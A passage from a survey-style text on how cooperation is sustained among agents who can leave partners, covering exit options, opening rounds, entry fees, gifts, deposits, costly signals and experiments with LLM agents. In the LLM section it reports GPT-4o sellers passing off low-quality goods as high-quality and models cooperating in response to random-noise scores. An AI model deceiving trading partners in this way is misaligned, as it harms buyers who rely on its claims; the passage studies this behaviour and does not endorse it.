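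Chen and colleagues study multipliers below 2 when the same agents meet repeatedly and may sit out any round. In simulations with groups of three, agents cooperated about 94% of the time. Cooperation was low when agents had to take part in every round, and also when they could sit out but met only once. Under the successful strategies, a defection is followed by one round in which everyone defects and one in which everyone sits out, and then cooperation resumes. Assortment plays no role because the agents never change partners.

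The payoff for sitting out, s, has to be low enough for this to work as a punishment. With a multiplier of 1.4 and contributions of 1, full cooperation pays each agent 0.4 a round, or 1.2 over three rounds. An agent that defects once gets 2 × 1.4 / 3 = 0.93, then nothing while everyone defects, and then s. Defecting is unprofitable if

0.93 + 0 + s ≤ 1.2,

so s can be at most about 0.27. It must also be above zero, or sitting out would be no better than mutual defection. In the simulations, a small payoff was enough to bring cooperation close to its maximum, and a large one reduced it because agents preferred the safe income. The option itself mattered more than how well it paid. Cooperation fell substantially only when attempts to sit out failed more than 90% of the time.

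The range is narrower when agents meet only their neighbours. Shen and colleagues placed agents on a grid where each plays with four others and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. When mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting on a cooperator pays 1.4, the results are:

| Payoff for exit | Long-run outcome on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Defectors take over |
| Above 0, up to about 0.49 | Cooperators, defectors and exiters coexist in a cycle |
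| About 0.49 to 0.52 | Cooperators take over |
| Above about 0.52 | Everyone exits |

In the cycle, defectors displace cooperators, exiters displace defectors, and cooperators then displace exiters. Cooperators take over only if the exit payoff is high enough to eliminate defectors but too low to eliminate the last cooperators first.

The pattern of contacts also affects the outcome. On a grid the cycles stay local, so one neighbourhood can be full of defectors while another recovers. When Shen and colleagues rewired the links almost completely at random, the swings spread through the whole network. For exit payoffs between about 0.30 and 0.35, a swing could eliminate every exiter. Defectors then took over because no exiters remained for anyone to copy, even though exit had a higher payoff than mutual defection.

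## The case that starting a partnership must cost something

Late cooperators earn only 1 in the first round of each new partnership. According to the third view, cooperation between anonymous agents always depends on some loss of this kind, because an agent that defects and leaves takes that loss again with its next partner.

The loss has a minimum size. Take an agent in a partnership where both sides already cooperate. Defecting gains it g − c, which is 2, and then it has to start again. If it cooperates, it still has an established partnership in the next round with probability r. Otherwise chance ends the partnership and the agent has to start again anyway. If an established partnership is worth D more than a new one, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

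rD ≥ g − c.

At r = 0.9, D must be at least 2.22, which is equivalent to limiting the payoff from starting again to 2.78 a round. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, describe D as payoff that agents have to destroy whenever a relationship restarts, even under the most efficient norm. Agents can do this by wasting the opening rounds, paying a fee, exchanging useless gifts or starting with small jobs.

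### Opening rounds without cooperation

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara study strategies that begin with a trust-building phase of T rounds. During these rounds an agent defects, and it stays only if its partner defects too. From then on it cooperates, and it stays only if its partner cooperates. An agent therefore loses its partner if it cooperates during this phase or defects after it. The name "trust-building" is a little misleading, because when all agents follow the same rule, they learn nothing about each other in the opening rounds. The phase only lowers the payoff from starting again with a new partner.

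If everyone uses the same T, a new partnership yields d in each of its first T rounds, when an established one would yield c. The two are equally likely to survive each round, so

D = (c − d)(1 + r + … + r^(T−1)).

Putting this into the condition above gives

r + r² + … + r^T ≥ (g − c) / (c − d).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1. One opening round is therefore never enough to deter defection, because a defector gains 2 for certain and loses 2 in the next round only if the partnership would have lasted that long. This makes the late cooperators of the previous sections vulnerable. At r = 0.9, an agent that goes through the opening round with one of them, defects in the second round and then leaves averages (1 + 0.9 × 5) / (1 + 0.9) = 2.89 a round, compared with 2.8 for the late cooperators.

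Graser and colleagues point out the same danger, but with their payoffs one opening round is sometimes enough. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4, a defector gains only 1 by defecting and loses 3 in each opening round, so one round deters defection whenever r is above one third.

Two opening rounds are enough in the trading example when r + r² ≥ 1, which means that r must be at least 0.618. Three are enough from 0.544. Longer phases bring the threshold closer to 0.5 without reaching it, so agents that can leave need slightly more patience than fixed partners do. They also earn less. The average payoff is (1 − r^T)d + r^T c, which gives:

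| r | Opening rounds needed | Average payoff per round | Highest average that still deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.62 | 2.78 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2.96 | 2.98 |

When partnerships are short, agents spend so much of their time in opening rounds that they earn little more than they would by always defecting.

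The last two columns differ because agents can't play a fraction of a round. At r = 0.9, each agent loses 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 over two opening rounds, although a loss of 2.22 would be enough. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that Eeckhout (2006) closes this gap with a random signal that both partners can see. In the trading example, the signal could assign 12% of pairs to a second opening round and let the rest start cooperating after the first, which would raise the average to 2.78. But this adds the assumption that such a signal is available.

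### Early and late cooperators together

The agents in a population don't all have to wait equally long before cooperating. Suppose most start cooperating in the second round and a few in the third. When an early cooperator meets a late one, the late one defects in the second round and earns 5, and the partnership ends. The risk of such a meeting makes a new partnership less attractive than an established one, so it partly replaces the second opening round. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2006) call this "double disciplining" in *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which uses an earlier version of the model.

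The two groups can coexist because late cooperators do best when they are rare. At r = 0.95, solving the model for the trading payoffs gives a stable mixture in which about 91% of the agents in the pool start cooperating in the second round and 9% in the third. Agents in this mixture earn an average of 2.88 a round, compared with 2.81 if everyone waited until the third round.

With these payoffs, a mixture of two such groups is possible only if r is at least about 0.944. At r = 0.9, the mixture needs more groups. About 84% of the agents in the pool start cooperating in the second round, 84% of the rest start in the third, and so on. The agents earn 2.72 on average, still more than 2.62. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that the shares must shrink by a constant proportion like this for every group to earn the same. Their claim that such a mixture is stable is weaker than their other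 results, because they assume that the shares quickly return to the same kind of pattern after any disturbance.

A population does better with some exploiters in it because fewer new pairs have to go through the second opening round. Every new pair in a uniform population goes through it, but in the mixture at r = 0.9, about 70% of new pairs consist of two early cooperators, which skip it. This benefit outweighs the harm done by late cooperators, the exploiters, when they break up partnerships and leave their victims with nothing for a round.

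The gain is larger when the temptation to defect is small. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give an example with payoffs of 60, 55, 0 and −1 and a continuation probability of about 0.9. Defecting gains only 5, while waiting a round forfeits 55. Nearly 90% of the agents in the pool can cooperate in the first round, and the average payoff is about 54, compared with about 50 if everyone waited one round.

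The mixture of Out-for-Tat cooperators and hit-and-run agents worked in the same way, so the second view also involves a costly start, though the cost comes from bad matches rather than a fee.

### Entry costs and gifts

Now suppose that each side pays an entry cost F at the start of every partnership and that everyone then cooperates from the first round. An established partnership is worth exactly F more than a new one, so the condition becomes

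F ≥ (g − c) / r.

At r = 0.9, the minimum fee is 2.22. An agent pays it again after a tenth of all rounds, so it averages 3 − 0.1 × 2.22 = 2.78 per round. This is the highest average that still deters defection. A fee can reach it because it can take any value, while the number of opening rounds must be a whole number.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's theorem that not everyone can cooperate in the first round still holds for the game without a fee. With the fee, a hit-and-run agent earns only 5 − 2.22 = 2.78 a round, so it no longer does better than the others. It can't avoid the fee by changing its name, because it has to pay for each new partnership.

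Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, proposed that gifts at the beginning of a relationship play this role. Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, reports their result, which in the notation used here is

(g − c) / r < F < (c − d) / (1 − r).

The upper limit on the gift's cost is the total an agent gains over a partnership from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. If the gift costs more than this, the agent would rather give nothing and accept mutual defection. The gift can cost anything from 2.22 to 20 at r = 0.9, but only from 3.33 to 5 at r = 0.6. The two limits meet at 4 when r = 0.5, which is the threshold for fixed partners, so no gift works below that threshold.

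F is the cost of the gift to the giver minus its value to the receiver. If two agents exchange gifts that cost 4 and are worth 4, neither loses anything, and a hit-and-run agent can pay for each gift with the one it receives. For F to reach 2.22, a gift that costs 4 must be worth no more than 1.78 to the receiver. Carmichael and Macleod therefore predict that people will choose gifts with little practical use, and conclude that the institution of gift-giving is useful even though the gifts themselves are not.

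A gift must also be hard to pass on. Otherwise, an agent could give each new partner the gift it got from the last one, giving up something of its own only once. Corbett suggests that this is why people bring flowers to a date and remove price tags from presents.

Corbett simulated 100 agents with payoffs of 19, 10, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.75, for which the formula limits the gift to between 12 and 36. Some agents cooperated after receiving a large enough gift and stayed with partners who did the same. The others gave the gift, defected and left. With a gift of 13, the population soon consisted mostly of cooperators, even when they began as a tenth of it. When defectors could reuse the gifts they received, they took over most of the population. When gifts were around 100, well above the upper limit, and defectors could recognise one another and skip the gift, almost everyone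 eventually defected.

These runs support the limits, but not the claim that a population would start exchanging gifts on its own, because every agent had to give one, at least in the runs with a single gift size. Corbett also compares the results with a version without gifts, in which everyone defects. The model's rules guaranteed this, because the cooperators cooperate only after receiving a gift.

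Agents on a marketplace could pay a fee to its operator instead of exchanging useless gifts. They would still lose 2.22 per partnership, but the operator would receive the money. If the operator then returned it to all agents in equal shares, an agent's conduct would not affect its share. The fee would therefore deter defection as before, and the average payoff would rise from 2.78 to 3. Neither Carmichael and Macleod nor Corbett derives this result, but it follows from the same comparison if the population is large.

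### Raising the stakes gradually

Agents can also make a new partnership less valuable by starting with small jobs. Ghosh and Ray let partners choose any level of cooperation. A higher level benefits both partners but also makes defection more tempting. They show that raising the level gradually can reduce payoffs by exactly the amount needed, without gifts or delays in finding a partner. An agent that defects must restart the same path, so in their words the path must "serve as its own punishment".

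Suppose the two trading agents can exchange part of a job and do the rest themselves, which moves every payoff proportionally closer to 1. If they trade a tenth of the usual work, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1.2, while defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 1.4 and the victim 0.9. If they trade a tenth in the first round, three quarters in the second and the full amount after that, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1.2 in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 3 in every later round.

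At r = 0.9, an agent that defects in the third round gains 2. If it then starts again, it earns 1.2 instead of 3 in the next round and 2.5 instead of 3 in the round after. Allowing for the chance that the partnership would have ended, it loses

0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 2.03,

so defecting doesn't pay. It pays even less in the first two rounds, when there is less to steal. The agents average about 2.78 a round, almost the same as with the smallest sufficient entry cost, although nobody has paid a fee.

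Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, also finds that simple strategies reach the highest level of cooperation possible under these conditions. Agents accept lower payoffs at the start of a relationship, which she describes as a bond. Watson's models of gradual cooperation (1999, 2002) differ because, as Ghosh and Ray note, they take the value of leaving as given, so they can't show how that value changes when everyone else starts gradually too.

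Some evidence of gradual starts comes from markets where courts and credit records are weak. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of lenders in a Pakistani district who gave new clients a small "testing loan" first. They also cite a study of Kenyan rose exporters who, when political violence forced them to cut deliveries, cut less for their longer-standing clients, as one would expect if an established relationship is worth more than a new one. But a lender would also start small just to find out whether a borrower repays, so the evidence doesn't establish that the purpose is deterrence.

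### Deposits and exit fees

An entry cost falls on every agent, including those that lose their partners by chance. A separation deposit falls only on pairs that split up on purpose. Each side posts a sum K at the start, and both lose it if either deliberately ends the partnership. If chance ends it, both get their money back. None of the papers above analyses such a deposit, but the same comparison gives its minimum size. A defector gains g − c and loses K when the partnership breaks up, so

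K ≥ g − c,

which is 2 in the trading example. The minimum doesn't depend on r, because the defector loses the deposit immediately and for certain. While everyone cooperates, nobody loses a deposit, so agents average the full 3 a round, apart from the cost of tying up the money.

A simpler rule, charging a fee only to the agent that chooses to leave, would deter defectors only if they leave first. A defector can avoid the fee by defecting and then waiting. If its victim follows Out-for-Tat, the victim leaves and pays the fee, and the defector moves on to its next partner for free.

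The victim could refuse to leave and defect back. The two agents would then earn 1 a round, each waiting for the other to pay. If the victim could find a new partner who cooperates, ending this wait would be worth

2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18

to it at r = 0.9. So the victim would rather leave even if the fee were several times the 2 that the defector gained. With a deposit that both sides lose, it no longer matters who leaves first.

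An agent that leaves because its partner defected loses the deposit as well as the 3 it missed in that round. The lost deposit matters only if some agents still defect, either by mistake or because they can't be deterred.

The marketplace also has to distinguish a deliberate separation from an accident, and a software agent may be able to fake a crash. If the marketplace instead keeps the deposit however the partnership ends, the deposit is in effect an entry cost that agents pay at the end. The minimum then rises from 2 to 2.22, and the average payoff falls back to 2.78.

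A more serious objection is that deposits make extortion possible. Suppose the translating agent threatens to end the partnership unless the spreadsheet agent pays it. The spreadsheet agent would lose its deposit of 2 if the partnership ended, so it would be better off paying any smaller amount. It would not agree to let the translating agent defect for a round, because it would lose 3 by doing so. With a deposit above 3, it would agree to that too. In this example, the deposit should therefore be at least 2 and no more than 3.

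Carrying out the threat would also cost the translating agent its own deposit, so the threat is believable only if the agent has another reason to leave, such as a much better offer, or has committed in advance to carrying it out. Repeated demands don't work for long, because the spreadsheet agent will leave once it expects to pay more than 2 in total.

Replacing the deposit with an entry cost doesn't remove this problem, because an abandoned agent has to pay 2.22 to start again and so would give up almost that much to keep its partner. Any arrangement that makes new partnerships worse than established ones deters defectors, but it also gives each partner some power over the other.

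### The temptation to skip the cost

Two new partners both lose from a costly start, so they have a reason to agree to skip it. Ghosh and Ray distinguish between a single agent breaking a norm and a pair agreeing to set it aside, and the conditions above rule out only the first.

Suppose r is 0.9 and everyone else begins with two rounds of mutual defection. If a new pair cooperates immediately, each partner gains 3.8. Neither has a reason to betray the other, because a defector would gain 2 but then lose 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42 in the usual opening rounds with someone else. The pair can skip those rounds only because other pairs still require them. If all pairs did the same, starting again would yield 3 a round, and nothing would deter hit-and-run.

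The same temptation appears after a defection. The victim is supposed to leave, but it would then have to pay the 2.22 entry cost to replace its partner. If the defector credibly offers to cooperate from now on, both avoid that cost by staying together, and the defector keeps its gain.

How far the cost would fall depends on which deviations are possible. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara consider newcomers who recognise each other by a new message. They behave like the residents towards everyone else but use a shorter opening phase among themselves. If the newcomers' own arrangement must also deter defection, the opening phase shrinks only to the shortest length that does so. In the trading example at r = 0.9, competition between norms would remove a third opening round but not the second.

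The requirement that newcomers deter defection among themselves matters because a gift too small to deter it can otherwise spread. In Corbett's simulation, some cooperators gave a gift of 13 and others used a gift of 10 among themselves. Those with the smaller gift earned more and spread, although 10 is below the minimum of 12 that the formula gives for these payoffs. If everyone had used the smaller gift, a hit-and-run agent would have earned 19 − 10 = 9 a round, and a cooperator 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 7.5. Cooperation survived for all 30 generations, while some agents still gave the larger gift. Corbett did not test how small gifts could become before defectors took over.

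Ghosh and Ray's solution relies on some agents being so impatient that they always defect. This gives a patient agent its own reason to be cautious with a stranger, whatever other pairs do. Ghosh and Ray show that if there are enough impatient agents, the best arrangement for each pair is also the best one that the population can sustain. They first proposed this mechanism in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996), where impatient agents make cooperation possible by raising the barriers to entry. Similarly, Kranton's *The formation of cooperative relationships* shows that agents are no longer tempted to skip the bond if they are uncertain enough about how much a new partner values the future.

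"Enough" can be a lot. Suppose the impatient agents in the trading example play hit-and-run, so that one round of mutual defection is enough to get rid of them. If q is their share of the pool, a patient agent that cooperates with a stranger immediately can expect 3(1 − q) in the first round. If it defects, it gets 1 from a partner that also defects. Two patient partners would therefore choose to wait only if

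3(1 − q) < 1,

which means that more than two thirds of the agents in the pool must be impatient. At r = 0.9 this corresponds to about a third of the whole population, since impatient agents return to the pool after every round. With fewer of them, two patient partners would still prefer to skip the opening round.

A marketplace can more directly remove the temptation to skip the entry cost by charging it before introducing the two agents. If it charged them afterwards, they could avoid paying by agreeing to trade somewhere else.

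## The case that costly signals show who intends to stay

Costs can also help to tell agents apart when the agents differ. In a population of identical agents, everyone pays the entry cost, so paying it reveals nothing about an agent. But suppose some agents on the marketplace are patient and want long partnerships, while others are opportunists that will defect and leave after one round whatever happens, perhaps because their owners reward only immediate profit. A costly signal that only patient agents find worthwhile would let strangers recognise them and cooperate with them from the first round.

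### What a signal has to cost

Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can see an applicant's qualification but not their ability. If less able applicants find the qualification harder to get, the employer can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. For this to work, the signal must cost the weaker type at least as much as it would gain by passing for the stronger one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states this condition formally. The signal must also cost the stronger type no more than recognition is worth to it.

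*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a signal as a message whose cost differs by type, as in Spence's example. A signal can also separate the types if it costs both the same but they gain different amounts from being accepted. At r = 0.9, a patient agent earns 30 over the ten rounds of an average partnership if its partner accepts it and both cooperate, and 10 if both defect throughout, so acceptance is worth 20 to it. An opportunist gets 5 from a partner that accepts it and 1 from a partner that defects, so acceptance is worth 4 to it. If every new partnership requires a signal that costs between 4 and 20, only patient agents will send it.

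In letters, a signal that costs S separates the two types when

g − d ≤ S ≤ (c − d) / (1 − r).

The upper limit is the same as for gifts between identical agents, and, as with gifts, no signal works when r is below 0.5.

The signal must cost at least 4 to keep out opportunists. This minimum is higher than the entry cost of 2.22 because an opportunist gains 4 from each victim, while a patient agent with an established partner gains only 2 by defecting. A signal that costs at least 4 also gives patient agents enough reason not to defect.

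Patient agents have no reason to pay more than it takes to show that they intend to stay. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds this in a model where a defender destroys money to show a challenger that it is resolute. The resolute type chooses the least costly act that the other type won't imitate. In the trading example, this act costs 4, which leaves patient agents with 2.6 a round.

They may do just as well without it. Suppose they accept every stranger and leave any that defects. If opportunists make up a share q of the matching pool, a patient agent meets q / (1 − q) of them on average before it finds another patient agent, and earns nothing in those rounds. Its average payoff is then

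30 / (10 + q / (1 − q)),

which stays above 2.6 until q reaches about 61%. That is about the share of defectors in the pool in the stable mix of Out-for-Tat cooperators and hit-and-run agents, so a signal would have gained those cooperators nothing. It becomes worthwhile when opportunists are more common than that, or when a single defection does more damage than one lost round.

### Badges that work with every partner

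If an agent can buy a badge once and show it to every partner, an opportunist can use the same badge to exploit ten partners over ten rounds.

| | Value to a patient agent | Value to an opportunist | Prices that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for one partnership | 20 | 4 | 4 to 20 |
| Badge for ten rounds | 20 | 40 | None |

Any price high enough to deter opportunists also deters patient agents. At a price between 20 and 40, only opportunists would buy the badge, as long as partners trusted it. A longer-lasting badge has the same problem, because each round it is worth 2 to a patient agent and 4 to an opportunist.

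A badge can work if something limits the number of victims. If others learn about an opportunist after its first defection, the badge is worth 4 to it, the same as a signal for one partnership. At a price just under 20, the badge separates the two types if an opportunist expects fewer than five victims. Without such a limit, a signal can separate them only if it is useless with other partners, like the work of adapting to one partner's file formats.

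Even a signal specific to one partner can fail if it becomes cheap to produce. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* models senders who can pay for AI help with work that others use to judge them. When access has a fixed fee but each use is cheap, the weaker type can save more from this help than the stronger type. At some levels of quality, only the weaker type uses it. Both types may then produce work of the same quality, so observers can't use the work to tell them apart. In the trading example, an opportunist wouldn't spend 6 on adapting to a partner's file formats to gain 4, but would if a conversion tool cut the cost to 3.

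### Honesty without waste

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that honest signals are reliable because they are costly, an idea known as the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a bird in good condition can bear the burden. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, the idea remained contested until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he took to show that every honest signal of quality has to be a handicap.

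Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, review the history of the handicap principle and reject the principle as erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, conclude that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit the sender, and that it stays honest if cheating would be less efficient. So a signal isn't reliable just because it was costly to send.

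If each side instead posts a separation deposit of 4, which it loses by leaving on purpose, an opportunist gains nothing by defecting and leaving. A patient agent gets its deposit back when chance ends the partnership, so it averages 3 a round, compared with 2.6 under the signal. But this deposit is larger than the 2 to 3 that suited a population of patient agents, so it makes extortion easier among the agents that remain.

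Promises can work in a similar way if breaking them is costly. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2017) models two partners who each promise a level of effort on a joint project and then choose how much to contribute. Each does best by contributing a little less than the other, so if breaking a promise has no cost, neither makes any effort. The paper adds a psychological cost that rises with the square of the gap between promised and actual effort. The partners can then sustain some effort if both are moderately averse to breaking promises, or if one is strongly averse and the other weakly averse.

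The strength of this aversion to breaking promises can also evolve in the model. When agents are likely enough to see how strong a partner's aversion is, the only stable population is one in which everyone has the same moderate level. A moderate aversion makes an agent's promise believable enough to draw effort from its partner, but leaves the agent some room to contribute less itself. The partners still contribute less than would be best for both. The result depends on agents at least sometimes seeing how averse a partner is to breaking a promise, which strangers in an anonymous pool have no obvious way to do.

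Messages that are free to send and have no consequences can't distinguish one type of agent from another. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proves this for networks in which AI agents advertise how reliable they are. If one message earned more trust than another, every provider would send it, so anyone who needs a provider has to treat all providers as average. Providers then have no reason to invest in reliability, and average reliability falls to the lowest level. A promise to stay has the same weakness when it is free to make and breaking it has no consequences.

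### Investing in the ability to cooperate

Some costly acts also make an agent a better partner. In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe give the examples of learning a community's language and training for a profession. In their model, an actor meets a new chooser in every round. The chooser can trust the actor, which lowers the chooser's payoff and raises the actor's by 1. The actor can then return the favour, which raises the chooser's payoff by 1, or cheat. Later choosers know whether the actor returned the favour the last time someone trusted it.

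In the main example, half of the actors are future-oriented and value a payoff in the next round at 0.75 times the same payoff now. The others are present-oriented and value it at 0.25 times. Returning a favour lowers an actor's payoff by 0.9 at first. The next chooser's trust is worth at most 0.75 to an actor now, which is less than 0.9, so all actors cheat and choosers don't trust them.

Before meeting anyone, an actor can make an investment that permanently lowers the cost of returning a favour to 0.5. Future-oriented actors will then return favours, because 0.5 is less than 0.75, but present-oriented actors still won't. What choosers learn depends on whether they can see the investment and how much it costs. With these values, the conditions for cooperation are:

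| | Who invests | Cost of investing | Highest cost at which choosers will trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers can't see the investment | Future-oriented actors | Up to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Choosers can see it, and it is cheap | All actors | Up to 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Choosers can see it, and it is expensive | Future-oriented actors | Above 0.25, up to 1.5 | 1 |

A present-oriented actor that invested could cheat the first chooser, but would then have a bad reputation. Before play begins, that prospect is worth 0.25 to the actor, so it invests only if the cost is 0.25 or less. At those costs, choosers learn nothing from an investment and still face a one-half chance that the actor will cheat. At higher costs, an investment shows that the actor is future-oriented, so choosers can trust it even when trust costs them almost as much as a returned favour is worth.

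Future-oriented actors will also pay more for an investment that choosers can see. If choosers can't see it, a future-oriented actor can instead save the money and cheat the first chooser, which is worth 0.75 to the actor. Visibility removes this alternative because choosers no longer trust an actor that hasn't invested, so the most the actor will pay rises by 0.75.

In simulations where agents copy successful strategies, the effect was weaker. With an investment cost of 1.375 and a trust cost of 0.75, cooperation appeared only when choosers could see the investment, and even then at low rates. With an investment cost of 0.375 and a trust cost of 0.25, agents cooperated less when the investment was visible than when it was hidden. Lie-Panis and Hilbe report that cooperation disappeared well before costs reached the limits in the theory.

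An investment that is visible to everyone is a kind of badge. It works in this model because a cheater's reputation follows it, so the cheater has only one victim. Suppose reputations didn't exist, and an investor could cheat a new chooser every round. A future-oriented actor would then value a life of cheating at

0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3,

which is twice the 1.5 it could get by returning favours. The patient actors would invest and then cheat, so the investment would say nothing about whether to trust them. The model also leaves out the decision to stay, because each chooser plays only one round.

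### Why successful signals attract exploiters

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) studies signals that start with no fixed meaning. In its simulation, each of 1,800 agents can send any of 100 signals, which cost between 0 and 0.5. A given signal costs every agent the same amount. Agents inherit a tendency to send certain signals and a rule about which signals to cooperate with. Agents that earn more have more offspring, and random changes introduce new tendencies and rules.

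With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived for 100,000 generations but remained less common than defection. In most encounters one agent cooperated and the other defected. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 and defecting on a cooperator gives only 3, almost every agent eventually cooperated.

A signal spreads in the prisoner's dilemma when many agents happen to cooperate with those who send it. But an agent's action depends on its partner's signal, so it can send a trusted signal and still defect. A defector's payoff is 4 higher when its partner cooperates, and sending the signal lowers that payoff by at most 0.5. As more defectors send the signal, agents that cooperate with its senders do worse and their rule becomes rarer. The signal then loses its value and is replaced by one that defectors don't yet use. In the stag hunt, an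 agent that receives cooperation does better by cooperating too, so a successful signal can last.

These signals cost far less than the minimum of 4 that the sorting condition requires. They still produce some cooperation, because new signals keep appearing before defectors catch up with them. Abolhasani and colleagues examined this with a simpler mathematical model that ignores any link between the signals agents send and the rules they follow. In that model cooperation dies out, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. When they added a bonus for rare signals, partial cooperation returned. They chose the size of the bonus separately for each game, so the result supports their explanation but does not establish that rare signals have an advantage of that size in the full simulation.

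Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was higher when agents played with their four neighbours on a grid, where neighbours often respond to a signal in the same way. But each encounter is one-shot in both versions, so agents have no partnership to keep or end. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a costly signal can show who intends to stay.

### Signals between language models

Language models often respond to messages that cost nothing. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In half of the games, the agents exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. Across all the games, agents changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages, down from 63.8% without them. Messages also raised the share of cooperative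 actions by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

Such messages work less well when one agent is selfish. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), two cooperative agents that could talk freely before a one-shot game cooperated at least 98% of the time on average. In pairs with one selfish agent, the rate fell to 27–51% in the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a different kind of free information. Before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they told each model how similar its decisions were to its partner's, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and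 stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each of these rates comes from only ten answers.

Some models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. The score above which such a model should cooperate depends on what it expects the partner to do otherwise. With the payoffs of the trading example, this threshold is 33% if the model expects the partner to defect, and 71% if it expects the partner to do the opposite of whatever the model does. Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that contained only random noise, so an opportunist that could choose its own score could easily win their cooperation.

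*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a costly signal. Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. Two agents that each maximized their own profit in a single round would each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half but would earn 0.9. The agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result.

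In one game, one agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. The first agent kept its bid at 0.1 for the next round, reasoning that this would reinforce its commitment and invite the other to match it. Its profit had already risen from 0.50 at the original bids to about 0.57, but it had given up a larger gain, since a bid of about 0.43 would have earned it 0.94 in that round. If the other agent had stayed at 0.5, the low bid would have earned only 0.23.

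All of this had been suggested in the prompt, which included an explanation of why lower bids would benefit everyone, an instruction to try a low bid as a signal of cooperative intent, and advice to punish a partner that exploited it. The experiment shows that the model could follow a signalling strategy, but not that it would have thought of one. Kundu and colleagues' agents had no signal to choose, because the researchers supplied the scores without requiring the agents to give anything up. Neither experiment included an option to leave, so neither shows whether agents would give something up, unprompted, to prove that they intend to stay, or whether their partners would believe them.

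In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to use a costly signal. GPT-4o agents sold high- and low-quality goods to other GPT-4o agents, who saw the true quality only after buying. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller 4, and passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned 6. In one version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by placing 8 in escrow. They got the money back if their claim was true and forfeited the money if a buyer successfully challenged it. The warrant was therefore free for honest sellers, while a seller caught cheating lost 2 overall.

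Deceptive sales averaged 45.8 per run when sellers had only their reputations to protect, and 14.0 when they could also use warrants. Both sellers and buyers earned more with warrants. But the improvement can't be due to buyers refusing products without a warrant, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product, with or without one. A seller interested only in profit would have left warrants off its deceptive products and sold them anyway. The prompts had also explained the warrant to the sellers. GPT-4o may also be a poor guide to newer models. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, it cooperated in some one-shot games even without a similarity score, while the newer models almost always defected.

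When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as without them. Warrants also depend on buyers checking what they receive. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a deceptive sale under warrant earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 earned by an honest sale only when p is above one quarter. A buyer can check a product's quality as soon as it arrives, but a claim about staying takes many rounds to check. Someone would also have to judge whether a partner left on purpose.

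## The case for visible records and binding agreements

On the fourth view, the opening rounds, fees and bad matches that anonymous agents put up with are waste. If agents could recognise a cheat, only the cheat would have to start again on worse terms, and if a binding agreement made defection unprofitable, nobody would have to. Either way, agents could average the full payoff of 3 a round.

### What a log of separations shows

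Suppose the marketplace publishes every deliberate separation. A single entry is weak evidence of an agent's strategy, because when an Out-for-Tat cooperator meets a hit-and-run agent, both choose to leave and both get the same entry. Longer logs are more useful because hit-and-run agents leave more often. In the stable mix of these two strategies at r = 0.9, a cooperator has about 4 deliberate separations in 30 rounds, and a hit-and-run agent has 30.

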